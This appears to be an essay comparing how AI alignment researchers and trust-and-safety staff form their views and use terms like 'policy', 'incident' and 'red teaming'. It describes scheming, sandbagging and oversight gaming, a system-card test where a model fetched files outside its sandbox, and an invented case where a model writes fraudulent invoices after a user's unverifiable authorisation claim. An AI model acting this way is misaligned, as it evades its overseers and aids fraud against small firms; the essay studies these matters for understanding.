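The most direct evidence of socialisation in alignment comes from the 2024 survey of MATS alumni. One wrote that "rapidly internalizing the world-models" of experienced researchers was the most valuable part of the program. Another compared learning about the field through seminars, peers and parties to osmosis, and found it hard to say who had taught them what. Of the 72 respondents, 82% said their peers accounted for most or a significant part of the program's value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

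Some alumni also became more committed. One doubted they would be as set on a career in AI safety without the community they had found. Another felt much more "in the alignment world" and expected this to affect big decisions in their life.

But fellows also absorb ideas that aren't about danger. The piece on world-models gives the example of learning the workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A fellow could adopt a mentor's whole understanding of transformers and still disagree with the mentor about extinction.

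Many fellows are also committed before they arrive. Thirty percent of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend. One called MATS the most significant event of their life apart from reading the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. That person had probably absorbed a good deal from the essays before meeting a mentor.

At least one fellow came away from MATS feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and their involvement slowed. If fellows who feel this way leave the field, those who remain will be more alike than the original group was.

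### A community that passes on its ideas

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups share an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters a great deal morally. They examined how the community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

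They describe a typical path into the field. A computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers from online forums in the evenings. A lab that hired this student would see someone who already held the field's views, even though the student had joined the group with only a general interest in ethics.

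In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many of the people drawn to these ideas had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, maths or physics, and some had studied philosophy. They often read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Similar training might make people receptive to the books, so the shared reading doesn't prove that the books persuaded them.

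The community's influence often seems to begin before a first job. In a 2023 survey described in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 329 respondents named their main influences without prompting. 25% listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 11% listed Yudkowsky's writing. Only 3% listed Redwood, a non-profit that does safety research. These influences are self-reported, and each could be a change of belief or just a useful introduction.

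Ahmed's team may have found a more unified community than exists inside the labs. They began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire and a prominent effective altruist. People who took its grants are quite likely to resemble one another. A researcher who went straight from a machine-learning doctorate to Google DeepMind might have had little contact with this community. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, and thinks institutions fell for its hype. Studying forums and prizes is a good way to learn how ideas spread, but it doesn't show how many readers accept them.

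### How much alignment researchers disagree

Senior members of the community seem to have disagreed about the main danger, which suggests that it didn't teach everyone the same doctrine. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI might take over the world, which was the most common account of how catastrophe could happen, while two explicitly rejected it.

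Alex Turner thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to. A trust-and-safety analyst would call that misuse. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and was more worried about extreme, permanent inequality, which she thought was about 5% likely. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in institutions such as banks.

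The interviewer sought varied opinions, though, and asked people for their own views rather than ones adopted from others. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky's more traditional arguments have been influential, was available. All this probably made the field look more divided than it was. All the participants were also at least somewhat persuaded that AI posed an existential risk, which may owe as much to selection as to anything they learned later.

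Four of the experts thought people in the field were too ready to adopt the opinions of a few leaders, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many did so without realising it. Eight thought the field was too insular.

The interviewer began the project worried that research into how AI works would mainly help developers build powerful systems sooner. The experts convinced them that better understanding does more good than harm on average. The interviewer may have adopted the group's view as a newcomer, or may have been persuaded by a good argument.

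New technology can change opinions too. Evan Hubinger defended the theoretical research of earlier years by saying that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Once such models existed, he thought all the best work was empirical. Someone who surveyed alignment researchers and found them growing keener on experiments over those years could easily mistake the effect of new models for the influence of colleagues.

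### Seeing both sides

Experienced trust-and-safety staff describe learning something different. Many of the 47 people Shulruff and Menking interviewed talked about "seeing both sides" of a dispute. Dhwani tries to speak to the people on each side before deciding. Harper said this had changed how she talks to people she disagrees with, which sounds like a task effect. Maisie's account is closer to a community effect, because she gave some of the credit to an early manager who encouraged her to see even predators as human beings and to separate what people do from who they are.

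Staff also learn the limits of general principles. Chloe had realised that a company's content policy would not win Saudi women the right to drive. Keeping a woman's post online might get her killed, so when she asks for its removal, the job is to find a way to protect her. Eleanor had seen colleagues panic, rush out an answer and then have to reverse it, and she valued a more measured approach.

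Protecting users was by far the most common reason the interviewees gave for doing the work. Heather thought everyone in the field wanted to protect users, whether from other people, the government, the company or themselves. But many people probably had this motive before they were hired. Rose called herself "a natural protector" who had defended her friends in the schoolyard. Ella loved a job that other people found horrible, which she attributed partly to "constitutional differences".

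Employers look for such people. Shulruff and Menking cite a guide to building a trust-and-safety team, based on experience at the video-call company Zoom. It recommends hiring people who "won't run away" from the subject matter and are comfortable with grey areas.

The interviews therefore suggest that staff tend to arrive wanting to protect people and learn at work how to do it. This conclusion is tentative because most of the interviewees were looking back over at least ten years. People who have spent a decade protecting users may remember themselves as more protective in childhood than they were.

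### Users or the company

In a 2023 study of trust and safety as a part of platform capitalism, Graham Denyer Willis concluded that staff mainly protect their companies. According to Shulruff and Menking, he conducted interviews and observed a group that brought together staff from several companies.

The two aims often lead to the same action. If a marketplace's fraud team removes 5,000 fake sellers, buyers lose less money and the marketplace keeps more of its customers. The team's priorities only become clear when safety conflicts with the company's interests, such as when an identity check would stop many scams but also put off honest customers.

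Some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described pressure to put the company first. Isaiah joined somewhat idealistic but found that his employer supported the work only as long as it benefited the business. Others said colleagues saw them as a cost, or as people who blocked new products. Jagan called himself a "mercenary", paid to do a task and not to have feelings about it.

People may arrive wanting to protect users and gradually learn to protect the company. If so, newcomers should be more concerned with protecting users than veterans are. Shulruff and Menking's sample is poorly suited to testing this because only three of the 47 people in it had less than six years' experience.

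Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Shulruff and Menking relied on what people said about themselves, and few people would say they went into child safety to protect a company's revenue. They also showed participants a draft of the paper, which helps catch mistakes but may make criticism harder to publish. Denyer Willis could compare what people told him with what he saw at meetings, but staff at a meeting between companies are likely to talk as representatives of their employers.

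Enforcement analysts at AI labs also work for companies with products to sell, so they probably face the same pressure, though Shulruff and Menking say their findings don't reflect how generative AI has changed the job.

### Frequencies and rare disasters

The work itself could teach the two groups to reason differently about risk. Sam, another of the 47, said there was a "right way to be wrong", which was to make the mistakes you would regret least, since mistakes are inevitable. He would rather inconvenience one person than let another be physically harmed.

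Suppose wrongly suspending an innocent user does 1 unit of harm and leaving a stalker's account open does 50. Suspending an account then does less harm on average whenever the chance that its owner is a stalker is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. An analyst who followed this rule would suspend many innocent people, and after a few thousand cases and many appeals, she would have a fair idea how many.

Alignment researchers rarely get this kind of feedback about the failures they fear most. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers have to show that catastrophic failures won't happen, so they learn little from a good average. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the important cases are the 0.1% it fails.

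Even a perfect test record may not be reassuring. Suppose a researcher runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no sabotage. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only sabotage rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the model takes 10 million actions a day, as many as 10,000 of them could be sabotage without contradicting the tests. The real number could be higher if the model can tell when someone is testing it. A few years of working with results like this would make most people suspicious of a clean record.

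The analyst and the researcher could both be weighing probability against harm and still disagree about what to do, because they have different disasters in mind. If the harm from a missed case rises from 50 units to a million, the threshold for acting falls from 2% to about one in a million.

Casework doesn't always teach people how common problems are, either, because reviewers mostly see what has gone wrong. For example, if a filter flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations and 2,000 of the flagged ones turn out to be abusive, one in five conversations in the queue is abusive, but those 2,000 are only one in 5,000 of all conversations. Some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees found themselves assuming the worst in their private lives too.

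"Vicarious trauma" is a lasting change in someone's beliefs about safety, trust and control after long work with traumatised people. The interviewees described experiences that fit this definition, including hypervigilance. This is probably the clearest sign of a task effect in trust and safety, although it concerns how dangerous the world seems in general, not how dangerous AI seems.

Alignment researchers don't always look for the worst case. Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot and found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Navaie argues that alignment researchers should reason about the worst case, but the pilot suggests that many don't yet do so. It is plausible that trust-and-safety work teaches people to think about frequencies while alignment work teaches them to think about rare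 disasters, but it would be wrong to assume this of any particular person.

### Field of work and trusted methods

Better evidence links a researcher's field to the kind of research they trust. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and about 71% of the survey respondents were academics.

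The respondents considered four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. For each, they rated the usefulness of research that involves people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and of research that doesn't, such as an automated benchmark. Bo's team then estimated how much more useful each group found the research involving people.

Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, favoured human research by 0.74 points on the rating scale. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points weaker, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Preferences were 0.33 points weaker for future risks than for current ones. For a serious future risk such as extinction, these estimates imply a preference of 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and almost none (0.09 points) among technical researchers.

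The fields largely agreed about how severe the risks were. If the same is true inside AI labs, alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff may disagree more about what would count as evidence of a problem than about how bad it is. But most of these people were academics, and a sociotechnical researcher at a university has a very different job from an enforcement analyst.

Some interviewees had felt pressure from the people around them. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was only there as a woman doing "woman" research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared about benchmarks planned to slip in the work they considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student had learned what to show people but still held the same views, which someone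 who read only the student's papers would miss.

Familiarity with research methods may matter more than cost in explaining why researchers' preferences differ. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical researchers rated uncertainty about human research methods as a barrier at 1.9, while sociotechnical researchers rated it at 0.87. Researchers in different fields reported similar shortages of time and money, so cost doesn't easily explain the difference in preferences. Cost still matters, though. One interviewee thought a computational paper could cost less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost about $300,000.

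Bo's team surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether training created these preferences. Someone who already dislikes the messiness of human data has a good reason to choose a technical doctorate.

### People who changed sides

People who move between the two occupations offer a rough test of whether opinions come from colleagues and tasks. If they do, these people's opinions should change after the move.

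At OpenAI, Andrea Vallone led research on how models should respond to users who seem distressed or too emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In January 2026, The Verge reported that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team. Her old subject was close to trust and safety, but she studied how models should behave and didn't enforce rules against users, so the move was a smaller change for her than it would be for a child-safety analyst.

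If Vallone's views change at Anthropic, it will be hard to say why. She changed employer as well as team, and she may have moved because she was already becoming more interested in alignment. Someone who transferred between teams at the same lab would be a better test of whether the work itself changes people's views. Dave Willner and Ben Nimmo can't help answer that question, because they did much the same kind of work at OpenAI as they had at the platforms they came from.

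Mrinank Sharma had a doctorate in machine learning and led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which is separate from the staff who review accounts. In February 2026 he announced in a public letter that he was leaving, and warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons.

Shortly before he left, Sharma and his co-authors published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that the model was undermining users' own judgement, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. A trust-and-safety analyst would find this kind of counting familiar. But Sharma's interest in everyday conversations wasn't new. In 2023 he had published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The later study therefore doesn't by itself show that safeguards work taught a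 machine-learning researcher to think in frequencies.

Cases like these show that someone can measure common harms and still fear a catastrophe. They also show that people can move at least part of the way between the two fields, but not how often a move changes anyone's mind. Nobody seems to have asked Vallone or Sharma the same questions before and after a move, and a resignation letter is poor evidence of what its author believed when starting the job.

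### A study that would separate the explanations

A better study would begin before anyone was hired. Researchers from outside the lab would give everyone who applied for alignment and trust-and-safety jobs the same questionnaire, and repeat it every six months for two years. They would keep surveying the people the lab rejected and the people who left.

The questionnaire should test reasoning as well as opinions. One question might describe a model that behaves oddly in one test out of 5,000 and ask what the team should do next. Another might describe an account with a 3% chance of belonging to a stalker and ask whether to suspend it. Applicants might guess what an alignment team wants to hear about extinction, but the right answers to these questions would be harder to guess.

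Suppose the questionnaire also produces a score from 0 to 100 for how much more someone fears the model than the people using it. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Alignment | Trust and safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| People hired, on their first day | 66 | 40 | 26 |
| The same people two years later, including those who left | 70 | 35 | 35 |
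| Only those still in the job after two years | 73 | 34 | 39 |

A survey of current staff would show only the final gap of 39 points. With the earlier answers, the researchers could attribute 20 of those points to who applied, 6 to whom the lab hired, 9 to people changing their minds and 4 to who left.

Some of the 9 points might have nothing to do with the job. If a frightening new model came out during the two years, everyone's score might rise. Comparing new hires with rejected applicants would help to show this. If the rejected applicants' alignment scores rose by 3 points and the new hires' rose by 4, working at the lab would account for only about 1 point.

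Rejected applicants may differ from successful ones in other ways, so it would be better to choose at random among equally good applicants. A lab is unlikely to hire by lottery, but a fellowship might fill its last few places that way. MATS already has a rough comparison group for the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026, because it ranked another 63 who got none. If everyone answered, and their scores varied about as much as MATS's risk-ranking scores, a study of these two groups would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference but could easily miss a smaller one.

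To separate community effects from task effects, a lab could randomly assign willing new staff to three months of either fraud cases or monitoring experiments, and separately randomise whether each person sat with the alignment team or the trust-and-safety team. Comparing the four groups would show whether people's reasoning came to depend on the work they did or on the team they sat with.

The lab's managers shouldn't see anyone's answers. New staff who thought their boss might read the questionnaire would have a good reason to write what the boss believed, and the study would measure how quickly they learned to do that instead of how their own views changed.

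## The words each group uses

Giving both groups the same questionnaire only helps if they read it the same way. If it asked whether "the policy" had improved since last month, a trust-and-safety analyst would think of the rules for users. An alignment researcher might think of the model, because in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, "policy" means whatever chooses the next action. Comparing their answers would then be worthless, even if both answered honestly.

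Some words are common in one group and rare in the other. Alignment researchers talk about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test. The term "sandbagging" appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the lab's published report on how it tested the model. Fraud investigators seldom need a word for feigned incompetence. Trust-and-safety staff talk about prevalence and escalation. These words cause few misunderstandings, because someone who doesn't know them can ask.

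Words that both groups use in different senses cause more trouble, because listeners think they have understood. Examples include "policy", "safety", "red teaming", "adversary" and "incident". "Classifier" and "jailbreak" mean much the same to both groups. The meanings in the table come mainly from TSPA's glossary and guides, OpenAI's card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model.

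| Term | In alignment research | In trust and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | Rarely used |
| Prevalence | Borrowed now and then for how often a model misbehaves | The estimated share of content, or of views, that breaks the rules |
| Escalation | Rarely used in this sense | Passing a difficult or urgent case on for further review |
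| Safety | Preventing harm from AI systems, including harm from their own aims | Protecting users from harmful or unwanted experiences |
| Policy | The model in training | The rules for users' conduct |
| Red teaming | Attacking a model or its monitors, often with another model | Experts looking for ways to abuse a product |
| Adversary | A user, or the model itself | A person or network trying to evade detection or disrupt moderation |
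| Incident | An unwanted act by a model, even if it hurt nobody | A harmful event, often one that a user reports |
| Classifier | An automated system that sorts items into categories | The same |
| Jailbreak | A prompt designed to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests | The same, at AI labs |

The two senses of "incident" differ greatly. Anthropic's card uses the word for a test in which Fable 5.1 fetched files from outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it was supposed to stay. This happened in one of thousands of trials. The model didn't hide what it had done or change anything outside the test, and Anthropic rated the severity as low. An analyst looking for harm to users would find none and might wonder why the event was in the report.

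Trust-and-safety staff don't always agree on terms either. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* warns that platforms use the same names for different measurements. It describes prevalence as the overall rate of violations, which teams normally estimate from a random sample of all content. Facebook (2019) counted views instead, so posts with more views were more likely to enter the sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and each of those gets 10 views while every other post gets 100. Prevalence is 1% by content and about 0.1% by views.

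### One fraud, two reports

In this invented case, a user tells a model that he runs fraud-awareness training for a bank. He asks for fake invoices addressed to small building firms, and the model declines. He then says the bank's security team has approved the exercise, and the model writes twelve invoices and a script for a follow-up phone call. A classifier flags the conversation the next morning.

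A trust-and-safety investigator might report it like this:

> This case is high severity. A user obtained twelve fake invoices and a call script aimed at small building firms, in breach of the fraud policy. He opened the account nine days ago and paid with a card that two other accounts also use. One of those accounts asked last week for a list of building firms in Ohio. I recommend closing all three accounts, keeping the records, and escalating to the legal team, who should decide whether to warn the firms and contact the police.

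An alignment researcher might write:

> The model refused a harmful request, then complied once the user claimed an authorisation it couldn't verify. Its reasoning included the point that a training exercise wouldn't need the names of real firms. It complied in 62 of 200 reruns with the claim, and in 6 of 200 where the user only repeated the request. The recommendation is to test whether such claims also work in other settings, such as requests to delete files, and to add these cases to the next round of training.

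The investigator doesn't mention that the model refused at first, or that an unverified claim raised its compliance from 3% to 31%. A manager who read only the investigator's report would close three accounts and might think the matter settled, although anyone could make the same claim again, including the same man with a new card. The researcher doesn't mention the other accounts or the building firms, so a manager who read only that report would order more tests while the invoices kept going out.

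Neither report shows how common the fraud is. TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety* notes that a well-crafted fraud may draw few reports because people don't recognise it at once. The problem is probably worse for a chatbot company, since the user got what he wanted and the victims never saw the conversation. The researcher's reruns don't depend on anyone reporting the fraud, but they measure the trick's success rate rather than how often people try it.

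The case also has elements of both misuse and misalignment. It is misuse because a person set out to do harm, but the model also failed to refuse as its developers wanted. Anthropic includes cooperation with human misuse in its assessment of misaligned behaviour, and found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model. A model can fail in this way without hidden aims if it accepts such claims too readily.

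### What 111 AI experts knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence on who understands the alignment vocabulary. Its author, Severin Field, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. The respondents rated how well they knew four terms from alignment and four from machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

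| Alignment term | Unfamiliar | Machine-learning term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | Logistic regression | 2% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | Markov random fields | 41% |

Only 21% of the AI experts surveyed knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources. The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, when 37% knew at least a little about it. About two in five experts were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard way of describing how a model learns from data, so their unfamiliarity with alignment terms may be partly because specialised terms of any kind are less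 widely known.

The AI safety researchers in the sample knew the alignment terms better than the other respondents, but were slightly less familiar with some machine-learning concepts, especially Markov random fields. This is weak evidence about safety researchers in general, because they made up only about 9% of the sample, and their average answers to the opinion questions are all consistent with a group of seven people. Most had come through one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Field didn't survey trust-and-safety staff as a group, so the results can't show how many of them would recognise "scalable oversight", or how many alignment researchers could define "prevalence".

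The experts who knew the terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers account for only part of this gap. Their average answer was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, about half the 41% among those who didn't know it.

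Other links were weaker. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

### Does vocabulary cause the disagreement?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. If he is right, teaching people the terms and the arguments behind them should bring their opinions closer together. But the correlation could also arise because people who already fear rogue AI have more reason to read about it.

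The survey included a small test of whether reading changes minds. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell. The fourth was a Wired article about misuse that didn't mention existential risk. People were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and a good course might do more.

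People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% were unfamiliar with that term, at least 14% accepted the idea without being familiar with its name, assuming the same people answered both questions. Some sceptics also wrote objections that didn't come from misunderstanding a term. For example, one respondent thought the most pressing risk was companies using AI unethically, not an evil AI.

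Translating terms settles some arguments. If an analyst objects that nobody consulted her before "the policy" changed overnight, a researcher can explain that by "the policy" he meant the model. The fraud case is harder to settle, because the investigator and the researcher could read both reports, agree on every fact, and still disagree about what an engineer should do next month.

Trust-and-safety staff already have terms for this choice. According to TSPA's guide to designing safer products, they usually assess a risk by its severity and likelihood, and the most common abuses, such as spam, are not the most severe. Suppose the engineer could either improve the fraud classifier, saving small firms $1.2 million, or study whether the model can evade its monitors. The researcher thinks the study would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in 100,000, which makes the study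 worth $10 million. The investigator thinks a reduction of one in 10 million is more realistic, which makes the study worth $100,000.

They use the same words with the same meanings, but the study is worth doing on only one of their estimates. No sample of past conversations can show who is right about an event that has never happened. Two people could also agree on the odds and disagree about how much weight to give future victims compared with a builder who loses his savings this week. In cases like this, translating the terms shows that people disagree about which harms matter most.

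In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) openly ranks kinds of safety work. One of his posts on the model's system card covers what he called "mundane alignment", and the next covers the kinds of safety he thinks matter most, including sabotage, deception and existential risk. He was reading one document about one model, so the ranking can't have come from a mistranslation, but calling some of the work mundane does make it easier to forget that the ranking needs an argument.

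### Fluency as a sign of membership

Using the right words shows that someone has spent time in a field, and some employers treat it as evidence in hiring. TSPA's glossary lists "child pornography" and "revenge porn" as "discouraged synonyms" for "child sexual abuse material" and "non-consensual sharing of intimate images". An applicant who uses the discouraged terms shows that she is new to the field, but she may still know more than her interviewer about how abusers find their victims.

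People in the field also chose these words for their accuracy. TSPA explains that the older term "child pornography" suggests an equivalence with sexual material made by consenting adults and plays down the abuse. "Child sexual abuse material" is more accurate and more professional, so using it can show that a person understands this difference as well as that they belong to the field.

The best reason to use technical terms is that they mark distinctions ordinary words blur, and save people from explaining those distinctions at every meeting. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations involve fraud. A classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate, because it is right about the other 9,900. Trust-and-safety staff and machine-learning researchers therefore both use "precision", the share of flagged items that really are violations, and "recall", the share of violations that the classifier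 catches. A classifier that flags 120 conversations, 80 of them correctly, has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, but its accuracy is 99.4%, barely higher than that of the classifier that flags nothing.

Alignment terms can be just as useful once readers understand them. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. For example, a student who wonders what the examiner wants is metagaming, while one who copies the mark scheme is gaming oversight. OpenAI rewrote its explanation of the two terms six days after publishing the card and removed a chart to reduce confusion.

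### Documents that both groups need

Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan wrote a glossary of trust-and-safety terms for a partnership of technology companies, and describe how they did it in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (2023). They hoped that it would help new staff, and that shared definitions would build trust in heated debates, as they believe a glossary of nuclear terms did among the nuclear powers.

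Badiei and colleagues' early definitions grew into long paragraphs of exceptions. They cut each to a sentence or two and moved the rest into a commentary, which increased agreement on the core meanings. Some of that agreement probably came from leaving the disputed parts out. CELE, an Argentine research centre, warned in its comments on the draft that presenting trust and safety as a discipline might suggest a consensus about its problems that didn't exist. Badiei and colleagues accepted that many of the issues lacked broad consensus. They also dropped terms that privacy and security specialists had already defined, which is sensible for a glossary but doesn't help two professions that have to work on the same product.

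A lab's usage policy has to define its terms clearly enough for people to act on them. If it bans fraud, enforcement staff need to know which accounts to close, and the people testing a model need to know which answers count as failures. Anthropic tests its models with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For longer conversations, its policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays the part. Before it could score its new tests on influence operations, Anthropic had to decide what counted as harmful, and it included partial help towards a harmful outcome even if the model doesn't complete the task.

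System cards also apply trust-and-safety terms to alignment. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would behave on its employees' coding tasks and labelled the results for misaligned behaviour. It reported 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than for the previous model, and called the overall prevalence "very low". Content moderators would recognise flags, severity levels and prevalence, but here the terms describe the model's behaviour.

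The two groups still don't fully share a vocabulary. Anthropic's card uses "policy experts" for people who know the rules for users and, fewer than 40 pages later, "the policy model" for the system in training. The card explains neither use of "policy", and a reader from either profession could easily be confused by one of them.

The two groups most need to agree on what their words mean when one group's judgement changes how the other group's system behaves. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes cyber defences that combine trained refusals with classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. According to the company's system card, it has also trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. If an investigator applies that label to anyone with a suspicious payment card, but the researchers who trained the model had would-be hackers in mind, Astra could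 refuse a harmless security question because of a billing problem.

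## What each group suspects of the other

Suppose an alignment researcher finds that a model has started refusing harmless security questions because an investigator flagged the user over a payment card. He might doubt the investigators' competence. He might doubt their motives, suspecting that they flag people freely to keep the company out of the news. Or he might doubt their priorities, thinking they are able and honest but work on the wrong problem. The investigators could have the same doubts about him. Either side can answer doubts about its competence by doing good work, but that won't settle doubts about its priorities.

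Alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff seldom accuse each other in public. Most of the accusations on record come from related disputes, such as those of safety researchers with product teams, academics with the alignment community, or AI ethics researchers with people who worry about extinction. These disputes show which charges people find plausible, but not how many people at a lab believe them about colleagues in the other group.

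### The factions at OpenAI

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes a "Safety clan" at OpenAI, many of whose members were early followers of effective altruism. Online forums encouraged people in the movement to take jobs at labs that seemed to need watchdogs, including OpenAI and DeepMind. People who join a company to keep an eye on it already distrust it when they arrive, so some of the distrust inside labs probably comes from who chooses to work there.

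That distrust was mainly of the company's leaders and commercial plans. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Hao five days after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Hao described one faction that had joined OpenAI to build products, and another that had joined because it believed its non-profit board could stop the products if necessary. ChatGPT divided them further. The first faction saw a huge commercial success, while the second saw people using the tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that development should slow down.

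Trust-and-safety staff deal with abuse of the product every day, and here that abuse supported the argument of the people who feared extinction. Both kinds of safety staff also had reason to resent ChatGPT's launch. According to a summary of Hao's *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, the launch took computing power away from research teams and left trust-and-safety staff struggling with policy evasion, abuse of free credits and inadequate tools. Many burned out, and departures and a reorganisation weakened the team. The main divide the summary describes is between commerce and caution, though a summary can miss smaller quarrels.

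The friendliest account of the other group comes from the trust-and-safety side. In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, co-founder Sahar Massachi introduces a podcast interview with Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher there. Massachi came away thinking that alignment was "also integrity work" because it involves structure, trade-offs and incentives.

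The good mood on the podcast is weak evidence of good relations, because most people wouldn't complain about colleagues on a podcast run by members of their own profession. Alignment researchers might also object to the label, since much of their work concerns what a model does when no user is misbehaving. Massachi complained about prominent commentators who say nobody is talking about a problem that other people work full-time to solve. An alignment researcher would annoy investigators in the same way by claiming to have discovered a form of abuse they had handled for years.

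### Doubts about competence

An alignment researcher could argue that trust-and-safety staff are too attached to rules. Written policies come from past cases, and a new kind of model may do something that no policy covers. Someone who has spent ten years applying policies might respond by writing another one, when they should find out why the model did it.

The closest example on record comes from the public-health worker who had heard that former government employees were "too rigid and rule-bound". Asked whether this came up with a particular type of job, the worker said it had come up in general conversations about changing careers and about certain projects, but never about specific positions. The people who said it were therefore judging a background without comparing it with what a job required.

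People could easily hold the same prejudice against trust-and-safety staff, who also apply written rules and have to treat similar cases alike. But trust-and-safety work, like public health, often involves acting on new problems with poor information. A platform can also change its rules in days, while a government department may have to wait for a new law.

According to the summary of Hao's book, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, before it had a mature trust-and-safety function. Without settled rules, it allowed some uses and banned others on shifting, intuitive grounds. When the text-adventure game AI Dungeon used the model to generate sexual material involving children, OpenAI's moderation tools often blocked harmless content without solving the problem. A child-safety specialist from a platform would probably have expected this kind of abuse and asked for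 better tools before launch.

Critics say alignment researchers can be wrong for years without finding out, because they test models in invented situations and show the results mostly to people who agree with them. Transformer reports that language-technology researchers are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

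Some of this isolation is deliberate. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, authors have to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual venues, including that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Researchers who feel this way are unlikely to ask enforcement analysts for feedback on their experiments.

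A team of researchers quoted by Transformer compares work on scheming with ape-language studies from 50 years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. The team worries that people who fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially because a small, overlapping group of researchers writes most of the papers. An analyst might simply ask how often the behaviour occurs when real people use the product.

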